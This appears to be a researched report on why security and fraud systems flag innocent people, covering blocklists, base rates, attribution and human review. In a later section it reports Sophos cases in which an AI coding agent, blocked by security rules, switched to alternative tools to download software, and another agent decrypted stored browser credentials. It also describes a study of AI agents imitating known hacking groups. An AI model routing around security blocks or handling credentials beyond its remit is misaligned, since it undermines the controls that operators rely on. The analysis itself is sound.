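The tests of newer models described above report accuracy but not calibration, so the evidence about their confidence comes from other subjects. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that LLMs are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Naming an attacker from limited evidence is hard, so LLMs are probably overconfident there too.

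*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could judge an author's age from the writing, a task closer to attribution because it also asks who is behind a piece of evidence. For five of the six, stated confidence either didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. The models did differ reliably in their average confidence, so a stated confidence of 90% was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

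Retraining may not fix this. According to the same paper, Xie and colleagues found in 2026 that training on fixed examples tends to produce calibrated confidence, while training with rewards for good answers produces overconfidence. But when Mezzi and colleagues trained GPT-4o on fixed examples, its calibration mostly got worse, possibly because they had few reports to train on. Until someone measures how well calibrated current models are on real attributions, an analyst has no good reason to copy a model's stated confidence into a report.

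### Can techniques identify an attacker?

Even a model that reads evidence perfectly is limited by the quality of that evidence. Attackers can change an address or a file in minutes, so many researchers, including Rani and Shukla, regard techniques as a more durable clue. They reason that a group has habits, so a list of its techniques can identify it like a fingerprint.

Many groups use the same methods. Criminals, spies and legitimate security testers all use ready-made toolkits such as Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, and most groups send phishing emails. A technique helps identify a group only to the extent that other groups don't use it. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* found that LLMs often treat a widely available tool as if it belonged to one actor. In one of its examples, a system attributed suspicious traffic at a financial network to the malware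 QakBot because the indicators looked similar, but the traffic came from a different malware family, IcedID.

False flags exploit this reliance on similarity. The best-known example, which did not involve LLMs, is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018. Early analyses pointed variously to North Korea, China and Russia. One clue was a hidden block of data that records which programming tools built a file, and which matched earlier malware from the North Korean group Lazarus. Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky found that this block did not fit the rest of the program and concluded that somebody had copied it in to frame Lazarus. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this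 one.

Kaspersky's researchers found the forgery by checking whether the clue was consistent with the other evidence. Software that ranks suspects by similarity doesn't check this, and would have put Lazarus near the top because the match was so close. LLMs can look for inconsistencies, but they aren't yet reliable at it. When *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* tested models on recognising false flags, GPT-5 had the best F1 score, 0.68, and the worst model, which was specialised for security, scored 0.29.

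AI may also make it easier to imitate a known group. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, gave AI agents the public ATT&CK profiles of five well-known groups and had them imitate those groups on isolated practice networks. They then measured what share of the observed techniques appeared in the imitated group's profile. In the ten runs in which the agents got far enough to show much behaviour, the share ranged from 55% for Lazarus (21 of 38 techniques) to 80% for APT29 (33 of 41). Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with access to such a model could plausibly pass for a state-backed group, and that attribution based on techniques is collapsing.

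The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. It covered ten runs, five groups, one attacking model (Claude Opus 4.6) and one agent framework, although a preliminary check with a different framework gave similar figures for two of the groups. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a company that sells such agents and benefits if people think they are powerful. The agents also used only a small part of each group's repertoire, at most about a third of the techniques possible on those networks.

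The 55 to 80% figure compares each run only with the group that the agent was imitating. A high share means little if the same techniques would match several other groups about as well, and they might, since every agent began in the same way whichever group it was imitating. Balassone and colleagues also write that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the imitations could pass for the real groups.

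Their second account, that AI-driven attacks look alike whoever runs them, would also be bad for attribution. Good imitation would lead analysts to blame the wrong group with confidence, whereas generic attacks would give them no distinctive pattern to go on. A careful analyst would then name nobody, but a tool that must always produce a name would give one anyway. Balassone and colleagues didn't run a direct test, in which analysts who don't know which group the agent was imitating would get the logs and either name the attacker or say that they can't tell.

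## How do innocent websites and addresses end up on blocklists?

Blocking a website doesn't require naming an attacker, so a business can end up on a blocklist even if no analyst suspected its owner of anything. MeetingTV blames a published report for its listing, but blocklist entries also come from other sources.

### How an entry gets onto a list

Blocklist maintainers collect entries from threat reports, automated crawlers, user complaints and each other's lists. Google compiles its Safe Browsing lists from algorithms and user feedback, and acknowledges that it may misidentify a safe site as risky. *MANTIS* (2025) describes a system for catching malicious domains early. Each day, the system starts with suspicious new domains, finds related ones in historical records of which domains pointed to which addresses, and uses machine learning to turn the results into a blocklist.

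To avoid blocking legitimate sites, vendors check the sites they are considering blocking against an allow list of trusted sites. Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2025) point out in *DomainHarvester* that vendors often build this list from rankings of the most popular sites. This protects well-known sites, such as those of banks and newspapers, but not a local plumber's. The researchers followed links from the websites of companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and compiled about 15,000 domains that they judged trustworthy. Of the six rankings of the top million sites they checked, the one with the most overlap contained only 12.8% of those domains.

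VirusTotal, a service that runs files and web addresses through dozens of security vendors' scanners, keeps a similar collection of trusted software. VirusTotal (2015) asked "very large" software developers to help enlarge it. Small companies therefore have the least protection against automated mistakes.

### Addresses that many people share

Many websites on one server can share an IP address, as in the bakery example, and so can many people who go online through one connection point.

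*The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) compared public blocklists with records of which domains used which addresses. Almost half of the listed addresses hosted a single domain, and fewer than 10% hosted more than 100. Blocking a listed address therefore cuts off no other site about half the time, but occasionally cuts off a great many. Blocklists can also include whole ranges of addresses. According to *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (2023), some ranges on the Emerging Threats list contain 65,536 addresses. Blocking a range that large is reasonable if criminals control all of it, but otherwise it blocks thousands of bystanders.

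People share addresses because the older numbering system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion. Many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address, a practice called carrier-grade NAT. The customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it. The practice is most common in places such as much of Africa and South Asia, where providers have few addresses for many users because organisations in North America and Europe received most of the large blocks decades ago.

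In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare published *One IP address, many users*, a study of the consequences by Giotsas and Fayed. They trained a model on more than 200,000 carrier-shared addresses, 180,000 addresses of proxies and private networks, and nearly 900,000 ordinary ones. It classified 98% of test addresses correctly. Cloudflare's systems labelled a median of 4.8% of traffic from carrier-shared addresses as automated, against 4.7% for other addresses. The average was lower for carrier-shared addresses, at 7% against 13.1%. Yet Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from carrier-shared addresses three times as often as traffic from the others.

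The threefold figure counts limits on traffic, not false accusations. A site limits traffic when too many requests arrive from one address, and a thousand innocent people sharing an address will easily send more requests than one household. Because the figure counts addresses rather than people, it understates how many people the limits affect.

Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, measured how much traffic such addresses carry. They used hourly request counts from a large content delivery network, a company that serves web pages from computers close to the reader. One household's traffic is jagged, but the traffic of many people adds up to a smooth daily wave. The researchers classed an address as massively shared if its strongest rhythm was 24 hours and its traffic was smooth enough for three simple waves to reproduce it closely.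 In a test, the combined traffic of about 75 or more single-household addresses consistently met the smoothness criterion.

In one week of July 2025, less than 2% of active IPv4 addresses met both criteria, yet they carried over 40% of the traffic. Carelessly blocking one of them therefore does unusual damage. Because there are so few, a vendor could plausibly identify them and treat them differently.

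In an early case, people treated contact with a shared address as evidence of hacking. On 29 December 2016 the US government circulated indicators for Grizzly Steppe, its name for a Russian hacking campaign. Burlington Electric, the city utility of Burlington, Vermont, loaded them into its scanning system. The next day the system raised an alert when an employee went to check Yahoo email and the laptop contacted a listed address. The utility isolated the laptop, which was not connected to the grid's controls, and told the federal authorities. The same day The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the power grid through a utility in Vermont.

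The Washington Post was wrong to report that Russian hackers had penetrated the U.S. electrical grid. *What the Washington Post's Hacked Electrical Grid Report Got Wrong* (Hackett, 2017) explains that the listed addresses were not used only by the Russian campaign, known as Grizzly Steppe. Many belonged to ordinary proxy servers, which both privacy advocates and criminals use to hide their location. The Post later reported that investigators had found malware on the laptop behind the story, but it was a common program called Neutrino that probably had nothing to do with Grizzly Steppe.

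The utility added to the confusion by first saying that it had "detected the malware". A day later, Burlington Electric Department (2016) wrote only of suspicious internet traffic, which federal officials had also seen elsewhere. In Hackett's *Hear the ‘Hacked’ Vermont Utility Manager In His Own Words* (2017), general manager Neale Lunderville blames a federal official for misreading the utility's report and leaking it. No AI was involved. At each step somebody left out a qualification, so a match with one address was reported as malware and then as a Russian attack on the grid.

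### Domains and addresses that change hands

Attackers abandon domains quickly, and anyone can then register them. *DarkDNS* (2024) examined 555,491 newly registered domains that disappeared before the study ended. Blocklists had flagged 37,188 of them, and 1,072 of those (3%) were on a list before their registration date, which suggests they had previous owners.

Many of the new owners behind the 1,072 figure may have been attackers rather than innocent buyers who inherited a stranger's record, because registrars had probably removed many of these domains for abuse. The count also excludes honest buyers who kept their domains.

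An internet provider may also give a customer the address that somebody else's infected computer had yesterday. *On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts* (2010) followed computers for two months and found that more than 60% kept one address throughout, but some of the others changed addresses regularly, typically every 24 hours. It concludes that a large portion of blocklisted addresses may be out of date within a day. That seems too strong, since most of the computers kept the same address, but lists can be slow to catch up when an address does change. In *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness*, a list from the security project Snort changed about 3% of its 812 entries a day. At that rate, an entry stays on the list for about a month on average.

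### Pages that resemble a scam

Immich is free software that lets people store their photos on their own computers instead of with a company like Google. In October 2025, Google Safe Browsing marked all the websites under the project's immich.cloud domain as dangerous, and visitors saw a full-page red warning.

*Google flags Immich sites as dangerous* (Rasmussen, 2025) gives the Immich team's account. Google warned that some pages tried to trick users into installing unwanted software or revealing personal information. The pages it listed, including login screens, were from test copies of Immich that the team creates automatically to try out proposed changes. Because of these pages, Google marked the whole domain as dangerous, including unrelated internal tools. The server that supplies Immich's maps kept working, apparently because the app contacts it in the background and users never open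 it as a page.

The team appealed through Google's Search Console, explaining that it owned the domain and that the pages were its own product. Google accepted the appeal within a day or two, but marked the domain as dangerous again after the team created another test copy. The appeal had cleared the pages without changing whatever had caused Google to flag them.

Rasmussen guesses that Google finds the address of each new test copy of Immich on GitHub, where the team publishes its code, then visits the page and judges it deceptive. This is plausible because a password thief would also put many copies of one login page at unfamiliar addresses. Some users who run Immich on their own domains reported the same warning, which is consistent with his guess.

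Although Immich had done nothing wrong and had won its appeal, its team decided to move the test copies to a separate domain, immich.build, so that a future flag would not take down everything else. It's FOSS's *Safe Browsing Flags Open Source Photo App Immich Web URLs as Dangerous* reports that the team had to move away from its .cloud addresses, and that similar warnings had hit other free software that people host themselves, including Jellyfin and Nextcloud.

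### Bad neighbours

Criminals often rent servers with nearby addresses, so some systems treat malicious neighbours as evidence against an address. *BotScan* (Alam, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how good this evidence is, using five years of reports on the servers that control botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices. In blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses, 0.75% of addresses had been reported as control servers for the botnet family Mirai and 0.53% for another family, Gafgyt. In blocks of 65,536 addresses, the share was 0.005% for both.

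Judging by those reports, a blocklist that treated every address in such a block of 256 as a control server would have a precision below 1%, though the true figure may be somewhat higher because reports miss some servers. *BotScan* searches bad neighbourhoods first, but counts an address as a control server only if it answers in the botnet's own protocol. In a test with 800 harmless servers and 528 malicious ones, its precision was 98.8%.

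New websites have no reputation, so their neighbours' reputation may matter more. This may explain some complaints about Apple's Safari browser in 2026. In *Possible increase in false positive “Fraudulent Website Warning” detections in Safari (2026)*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer wrote that Safari began warning visitors a week after he registered two domains, although Google's list and VirusTotal showed nothing. Another had moved his product to a new domain and redirected visitors from the old one, and Safari flagged the new domain almost immediately. He also found that Safari stores separate lists from Google and Apple, so it may still warn about a site that isn't on Google's list.

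A participant then noticed that all four domains were hosted by Aeza, a Russian company under US sanctions. That could be the cause, but the thread contains no explanation from Apple.

In another complaint, *Safari shows "Fraudulent Website Warning" for clean domain* (2026), the owner of a travel site wrote that an advertising network had caused the original flag. He said he removed the network the day the warning appeared and changed hosts. Other lists cleared the site, but Safari's warning remained for over a week. These accounts come from people who want their sites unblocked, and nobody independent checked them. They don't show how often Apple is wrong.

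### Copies that look like confirmation

Ten vendors' verdicts on a file may rest on a single investigation, just as other organisations' notices about DarkSpectre rested on Koi's report alone. In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky showed journalists how this can happen, in an experiment described in *On the way to better testing* on its research site, Securelist. Staff created 20 harmless files, added a false detection for ten of them to Kaspersky's product, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies detected those ten files as malicious.

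Kaspersky conceded that some of these detections probably came from the other products' own overly sensitive rules. ESET, a rival company, added on its blog WeLiveSecurity (2010) that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. Even so, the two companies later agreed in a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that false positives can spread from vendor to vendor.

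Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, had a similar experience, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). It gave a testing laboratory two harmless files and told the laboratory so. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and half of the products flagged them a week later, although Dr.Web's never had.

Vendors had a commercial reason to copy one another's verdicts. Magazines tested antivirus products on huge collections of files that nobody had checked by hand, so a product that correctly ignored a harmless file looked worse than one that flagged it along with the majority. Readers commenting on the KrebsOnSecurity article also gave a practical reason, which is that no company can examine over 100,000 new samples a day by itself, so it makes sense to divide the work. But then only one company has looked at each file, and a customer who counts verdicts can't see that. Copying also lets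 someone plant a false entry. In 2015 Reuters reported that, according to anonymous former employees, Kaspersky had tricked rivals' products into flagging harmless files. Its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, denied it.

Later research suggests that copying persisted. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) cites a study that modelled which antivirus products changed their verdicts to match others and concluded that the practice was widespread. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (Choo, Nabeel and colleagues, 2022) analysed the verdicts of 95 scanners on web addresses between July 2019 and January 2022. Among the scanners that detected phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords, 27% agreed closely with others on which pages to flag, compared with 5% for malware pages. In some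 pairs, one scanner always came before the other. Webroot, for example, always came before alphaMountain.ai on phishing pages, and the two had similar patterns of verdicts. Copying could explain this, but so could two vendors independently looking for the same warning signs.

Two scanners are much more likely to wrongly flag the same site if one copies the other. Suppose each wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless sites. If their mistakes are independent, both will flag only 1 in 10,000 harmless sites. If the second scanner copies the first, both will flag 1 in 100, and the second verdict adds no evidence.

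Requiring flags from at least two scanners removes many false positives. Chiba and colleagues ran 10,000 of the most popular domains through VirusTotal. At least one scanner flagged 558 of them, but only 106 had two or more flags. They report that three scanners cause most false positives, and that over 80% of the false positives with a single flag came from these three. They don't name the scanners or publish the data behind the figure. VirusTotal's *False Positive Contacts* says that even 5 detections out of 60 don't automatically mean that something is bad.

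The first mistake in a chain can now also be a story that a language model invented. CyberScoop's *Ghost breaches*, a 2026 opinion piece by two consultants at FTI Consulting, describes a company that had to respond to detailed reports of a data breach that never happened. In another case, a news site's redesign gave old articles new dates, and AI news aggregators presented a years-old breach as current. The consultants warn that such stories can enter threat feeds and risk scores. They don't name the companies or claim that any feed took in these particular stories, so this route to a false listing is plausible but not documented.

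### Why wrong entries stay

A vendor that imports a list keeps its own copy. If the source later deletes an entry, the vendor's copy of that entry remains unless the vendor's software also processes deletions or the entry has an expiry date. VirusTotal's *I am experiencing a false positive* says that VirusTotal can't remove another company's detection, so owners must dispute it with each vendor. Even after a vendor withdraws its verdict, VirusTotal may keep showing an old stored result until its staff clear it.

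Some vendors rarely recheck the sites they have flagged. Choo and colleagues found that some scanners, including those of Fortinet and Webroot, still labelled a web address as phishing or malicious after the site no longer existed. Such a label does harm only when someone reuses the name.

An entry is also hard to correct when nobody recorded the reason for it. In *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025) tested three free blocklists on real traffic from a network that serves schools and other institutions in Wisconsin. They collected a week of answers from the network's DNS servers, which translate domain names into addresses, and counted how many of the 1.79 million names users had looked up were on each list.

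| List | Names users looked up that were on the list | Of these, also on another list |
|---|---|---|
| Open Threat Exchange (phishing and scams) | 27 | 3 |
| HaGeZi Threat Intelligence Feed | 2,907 | 30 |
| Prigent Malware | 236 | 27 |

No name was on all three lists. The lists sometimes contradicted each other, as when one maintainer kept blocking a frequently visited domain that another made sure to leave unblocked. Plonka and colleagues didn't check which names were really malicious, so the small overlap could mean that each list catches threats the others miss, or that each has its own mistakes. They mainly complain that users can't easily find out why a domain is on a list. Without knowing the reason, even a maintainer with a duty to remove wrong entries can't check whether the original evidence still holds. Plonka and colleagues expect AI-driven blocking to make it even harder to know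 what a service blocks, why, and since when.

### What blocklists miss

Besides blocking innocent sites, blocklists miss many real threats and list others late. Alam and colleagues found 896 working botnet servers, 112 of which were missing from three widely used threat feeds. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), the fastest list compared, run by an industry body called the Anti-Phishing Working Group, took a median of 42 days to detect phishing domains. Another list, Phishunt.io, typically flagged the same domains more than two years later. *DarkDNS* found that 94% of blocklist entries for very short-lived malicious domains appeared after the domain was gone.

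People can lose their savings when a blocklist misses a phishing page, and a business can lose customers when its site is wrongly blocked. List maintainers have more reason to worry about missed phishing, because the victims are often their own customers, whereas the owner of a blocked site usually isn't. As with the cut-offs for fraud scores, a lower threshold for listing sites catches more phishing but blocks more innocent sites. But an entry added after an attacker has abandoned a domain protects hardly anyone, and it may still be there to block the next person who registers the name.

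No one knows how many blocklist entries are wrong overall, mainly because it is so hard to establish the truth about each one. Choo and colleagues had five experts examine 3,800 web addresses that at least one scanner had flagged. The experts classified 421 as benign and 352 as malicious. The other 3,027 showed no clear signs either way, or the experts disagreed about them. The innocent share of the sample could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 91%. Even an exact figure would not apply to blocklists in general, because the researchers didn't draw a simple random sample and a single scanner's flag is weaker evidence than a blocklist entry.

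Companies that handle appeals could at least count how many listings they reverse. That would still leave out owners who never appeal, including those who don't know they are on a list.

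## Why can an accurate detector still flag mostly innocent people?

Nobody knows what share of blocklist entries are wrong, but if a detector's error rates are known, anyone can calculate what share of its flags are wrong. That share depends as much on how rare guilty people are as on how accurate the detector is.

### A million payments

Suppose a bank screens a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, so it flags 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 honest ones. About 92% of the 10,890 flagged payments are therefore honest, which gives the detector a precision of about 8%.

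If π is the base rate, r the share of guilty cases caught and f the false positive rate, then:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table shows what happens to the same detector, on a million payments, as fraud becomes more common.

| Share of payments that are fraudulent | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
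| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 15 in 100 | 135,000 | 8,500 | 94% |

The number of wrong flags barely changes across the first three rows because nearly all the payments in each are honest, while the number of correct flags rises in proportion to the fraud. A test sample with plenty of fraud therefore makes a detector look much better than it will be in use. This detector would have a precision of 99% on a sample that is half fraud.

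Raising the detector's threshold can greatly reduce wrong flags, but it lets more fraud through. Suppose the bank raises it until the detector catches only 60% of the fraud but flags just 0.05% of honest payments. That gives 600 right flags and about 500 wrong ones, a precision of 55%. Compared with the lower threshold, the bank wrongly flags about 9,500 fewer honest payments but misses 300 more fraudulent ones. To get half its flags right while still catching 90% of the fraud, it would need a detector that wrongly flags fewer than one honest payment in 1,100.

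### What "99% accurate" leaves out

Accuracy usually means the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly. The bank's original detector classifies 900 fraudulent and 989,010 honest payments correctly, so it is 99% accurate even though 92% of its flags are wrong. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

Accuracy also counts missed attacks and false alarms together. *100 Wrong Verdicts a Day*, a blog post by the vendor D3 Security about AI systems advertised as "99% accurate", gives an example of a missed attack. The model searches for signs of a well-known software flaw, some of the searches fail, and it treats the missing results as evidence that there was no attack. The 1% of wrong verdicts could equally be false alarms. To work out how many innocent people a product will flag, a buyer needs its false positive rate and an estimate of the base rate among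 their own customers.

### Choosing the threshold

Let p be the probability that a payment with a given score is fraudulent, M the cost of missing a fraud, and F the cost of a false alarm. Approving the payment costs pM on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)F. Blocking is cheaper when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed fraud costs the bank $100 and a false alarm costs it $5, the bank saves money by blocking every payment with more than a 4.8% chance of being fraudulent. Among payments right at that threshold, about 20 of every 21 are honest. If the bank also counted a $45 loss to each honest customer it blocked, a false alarm would cost $50 and the threshold would rise to 33%.

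*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) estimates these costs for a large online shop. It puts the cost of a missed fraud at three times the payment, because the shop loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraudsters. It puts the cost of refusing an honest customer at 0.8 times the payment, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times the payment. Under the formula, the shop therefore gains by refusing any payment with more than a 21% chance of being fraudulent, even though almost four in five customers at that threshold are honest.

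The shop's estimate leaves out the harm to the customer, who may have missed a flight or been embarrassed at home. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* calculates the benefit of automating decisions by adding up the saved review costs and the effects on fraud losses. It accounts for blocked honest payments only by multiplying their total value by a "friction" parameter, so a refused $40 payment for medicine counts the same as a refused $40 payment for a video game.

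This is a reasonable way for a company to count its own money. But the company sets the threshold, so a loss that falls only on the customer doesn't affect the threshold unless the customer leaves, complains or sues. The company may not know about the loss, because once it blocks a payment, it can't see whether the payment would have been fine.

Institutions bear some of the burden of false alarms. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an industry estimate that false alarms take up about 27% of financial crime teams' working hours. A bank can save those hours by flagging fewer payments, but it can also save them by blocking payments automatically.

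### Lawsuits over ignored alerts

Fraud victims push banks to intervene more often. Morgan & Morgan's *Can Banks Be Held Responsible for Failing to Stop an Elder Scam?* describes a lawsuit by an 80-year-old Miami resident who lost more than $1.3 million to an investment scam. The plaintiff, whom the firm represents, says Chase processed 30 suspicious transactions although its own systems had flagged several. Chase denies liability, and a federal court has refused to dismiss the case but has not decided who is right. *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?* (Place, 2026) reports on a 76-year-old PNC customer who lost $390,000. PNC says it had no obligation to step in, but a state judge has let the lawsuit go ahead.

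Other victims have lost similar claims. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a blog by lawyers who work on such cases, describes how a court dismissed one over wire transfers. The lawyers argue that neither the customer's age nor the scam changes the rules for transfers, and that a bank doesn't breach its contract by following a customer's instructions.

An alert leaves a record that a victim's lawyers can ask for. Gilfix and Gicqueau, two lawyers, write in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that documented alerts and review decisions may shape disputes over what a bank knew before it released the money. This raises the cost of a miss, which is M in the example. If M rises from $100 to $200, the threshold falls from 4.8% to 2.4%, and the bank blocks more honest customers. But a victim can't easily accuse a bank of ignoring an alert that its system never raised,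 so the same lawsuits could also encourage banks to flag less. The court cases don't show which effect is stronger.

### AI agents that look like attackers

In security monitoring, the base rate is usually far lower than in payments. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and a negligible fraction are confirmed as break-ins. Suppose a company records 10 million events a day and 10 of them belong to an attack. A rule that catches all 10 but also flags 0.1% of the harmless events raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 0.1% of its alerts are correct. For half its alerts to be correct, the rule could flag only one harmless event in a million.

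A rule can also get worse without anyone changing it, because harmless behaviour changes. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes a week of data from Windows computers in June 2026, in which AI coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex triggered rules that the security company had written to catch intruders. Measured by the number of computers affected, 56.2% of the blocks came from rules against stealing passwords and other credentials, and 28.8% from rules against running suspicious code.

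In one case, Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a built-in Windows tool that attackers often misuse, and Sophos's software blocked it. Codex tried several variations, then switched to another such tool, which a second rule blocked. Switching methods after a failure used to be a sign of a live attacker. In another case, Claude Code triggered a rule by using an add-on that decrypted the browser's stored credentials to automate a browsing session. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but says the rule fired correctly, because the action is risky whoever does it.

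A block can therefore be justified even when an accusation would not be. The developer who started the agent hasn't tried to steal anyone's passwords, but an analyst who sees only the alert could easily think they have.

Sophos writes that the shift "is not large yet". It gives shares rather than counts, so its data don't show how much precision has fallen. In an invented example, a rule fires on 20 attacked machines and 5 harmless ones a month, so its precision is 80%. If agents then trigger it on 200 harmless machines a month, its precision falls to 9%, although it still catches every attack it caught before.

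Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* gives real figures for a related problem. It reviews 86 cases from the year to June 2026 that carried a tag for AI activity. Only 34 (40%) involved attackers using or exploiting AI. Another 25 involved harmless AI developer tools that had set off alarms. The other 27 contained an AI keyword only incidentally, so some of them may have been attacks of another kind. Investigators also found four genuine cases that the tag had missed.

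### Do human reviewers catch wrong flags?

Institutions often rely on human reviewers to catch wrong flags. The main worry is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of 25 security operations staff, found that overreliance on language models was a central concern. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the other nine had used online workers with little reason to be careful.

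The most relevant experiment, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), tested a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees, with 167 professional security analysts as participants. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 real emails in the collection, so Bono planted errors by attaching a false verdict and a plausible justification to certain emails. Each analyst judged 25 emails, including a harmless one that the agent had called malicious and a malicious one that it had called harmless. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group judged the same kinds of email without AI.

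| Planted mistake | Analysts who got it wrong with the agent | Analysts who got it wrong without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless email called malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious email called harmless | 46% | 17% |

The agent made analysts much more likely to miss an attack but had no statistically significant effect on wrong accusations. Bono reasonably concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts. However, roughly half of the wrong accusations still stood after review, whether or not the analyst had seen the agent's verdict. Each analyst also saw only one wrongly accused email, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

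The scoring gave the analysts a reason to err towards accusation. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, because Microsoft considers missing a malicious email much worse than raising a false alarm. On points alone, their best choice was to call an email malicious if it had more than a 20% chance of being so. The control group wrongly called about a third of the ordinary harmless emails malicious. Review still helped a little. When an agent's "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time, the analysts' checks raised that to 88%.

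Wrong flags can also be hard to catch because the detector has already removed the easy ones. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people pairs of photographs that commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched. Reviewers didn't know what the software had decided, so automation bias played no part. They accepted 8.5% of the wrong matches at a lower security setting and 21% at a higher one, where only people who look very alike still match. The higher setting still protects more people overall, since it produced up to a hundred times fewer wrong matches.

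Showing reviewers the fraud score may help them refuse fewer honest payments. Amarasinghe and colleagues asked three professional fraud analysts to judge payments that a shop's model had found neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. About 15% of these were fraudulent. When the analysts saw only the payment's details, they wrongly refused 18.7% of honest payments. When they also saw the model's score, they refused 12%, and they took 51 seconds per payment instead of 79. But they always worked without the score first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Even with the score, 58% of the payments they refused were honest.

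The researchers tried three common methods of explaining the score by listing the features that had raised or lowered it. None significantly improved the analysts' decisions, and on average the explanations slowed the analysts down, although they felt more confident. Explanations built from random or irrelevant features gave similar results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations of AI advice raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

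False flags can also survive review because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checking AI suggestions were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts online put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A bank that requires a written justification for clearing a customer, but not for confirming a flag, is therefore likely to get more confirmed flags.

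Training may reduce misplaced trust in algorithms, though the evidence is indirect. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a simulated target identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust in the algorithm than members of the public of similar age and education. Cadets learn about AI and military decisions, but they also differ from the public in other ways, so the gap may not be due to training.

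A reviewer can make the correct decision without understanding the case. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, asked 12 analysts at one security centre to judge six real alarms from their own systems in 30 minutes, without AI. The analysts were right in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations gave the true cause. Eleven of the 12 recognised that a set of alarms caused by ordinary developer activity was a false alarm, but only one could explain why. Some explanations just repeated the alarm's name or copied the system's output, which would be of little use to a flagged person who wanted to know the reason.

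Reviewers can also check the wrong thing. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank breached own policy by failing to ask about purpose of payment* (2026) describes a New Zealand bank whose system flagged a customer's transfer to Luxembourg. The bank called him and confirmed that he was making the payment himself, but didn't ask what it was for, although its own policy required it to. He believed he was investing in cryptocurrency and sent $95,000 in three transfers.

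## What happened to people wrongly flagged by government fraud systems?

Banks seldom publish how often they wrongly flag customers, but government agencies sometimes have to, because courts, auditors and legislators can demand the figures. The fullest records of how wrong flags affect people therefore come from benefit programmes.

Most of the systems in those records were not AI. Some applied fixed rules that officials had written. Others were data matches, which flag people whose details differ between two sets of records. Of the five systems below, only the Dutch one certainly included a learned model, which uses past cases to find features associated with fraud.

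| System | How it flagged people | What a flag led to | How many were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, unemployment benefit, 2013–15 | Data match, then fixed rules | Fraud finding, penalty, seized wages and tax refunds | 85% of findings made by computer alone |
| Australia, welfare, 2015–19 | Data match and averaging | Debt notice | Unlawful debts for about 433,000 people |
| UK, child benefit, 2025 | Data match | Payments stopped at once | 59% of 23,794 |
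| California, unemployment benefit, 2020–21 | Vendor's score, based at least partly on rules | Payments stopped at once | At least 600,000 of 1.1 million |
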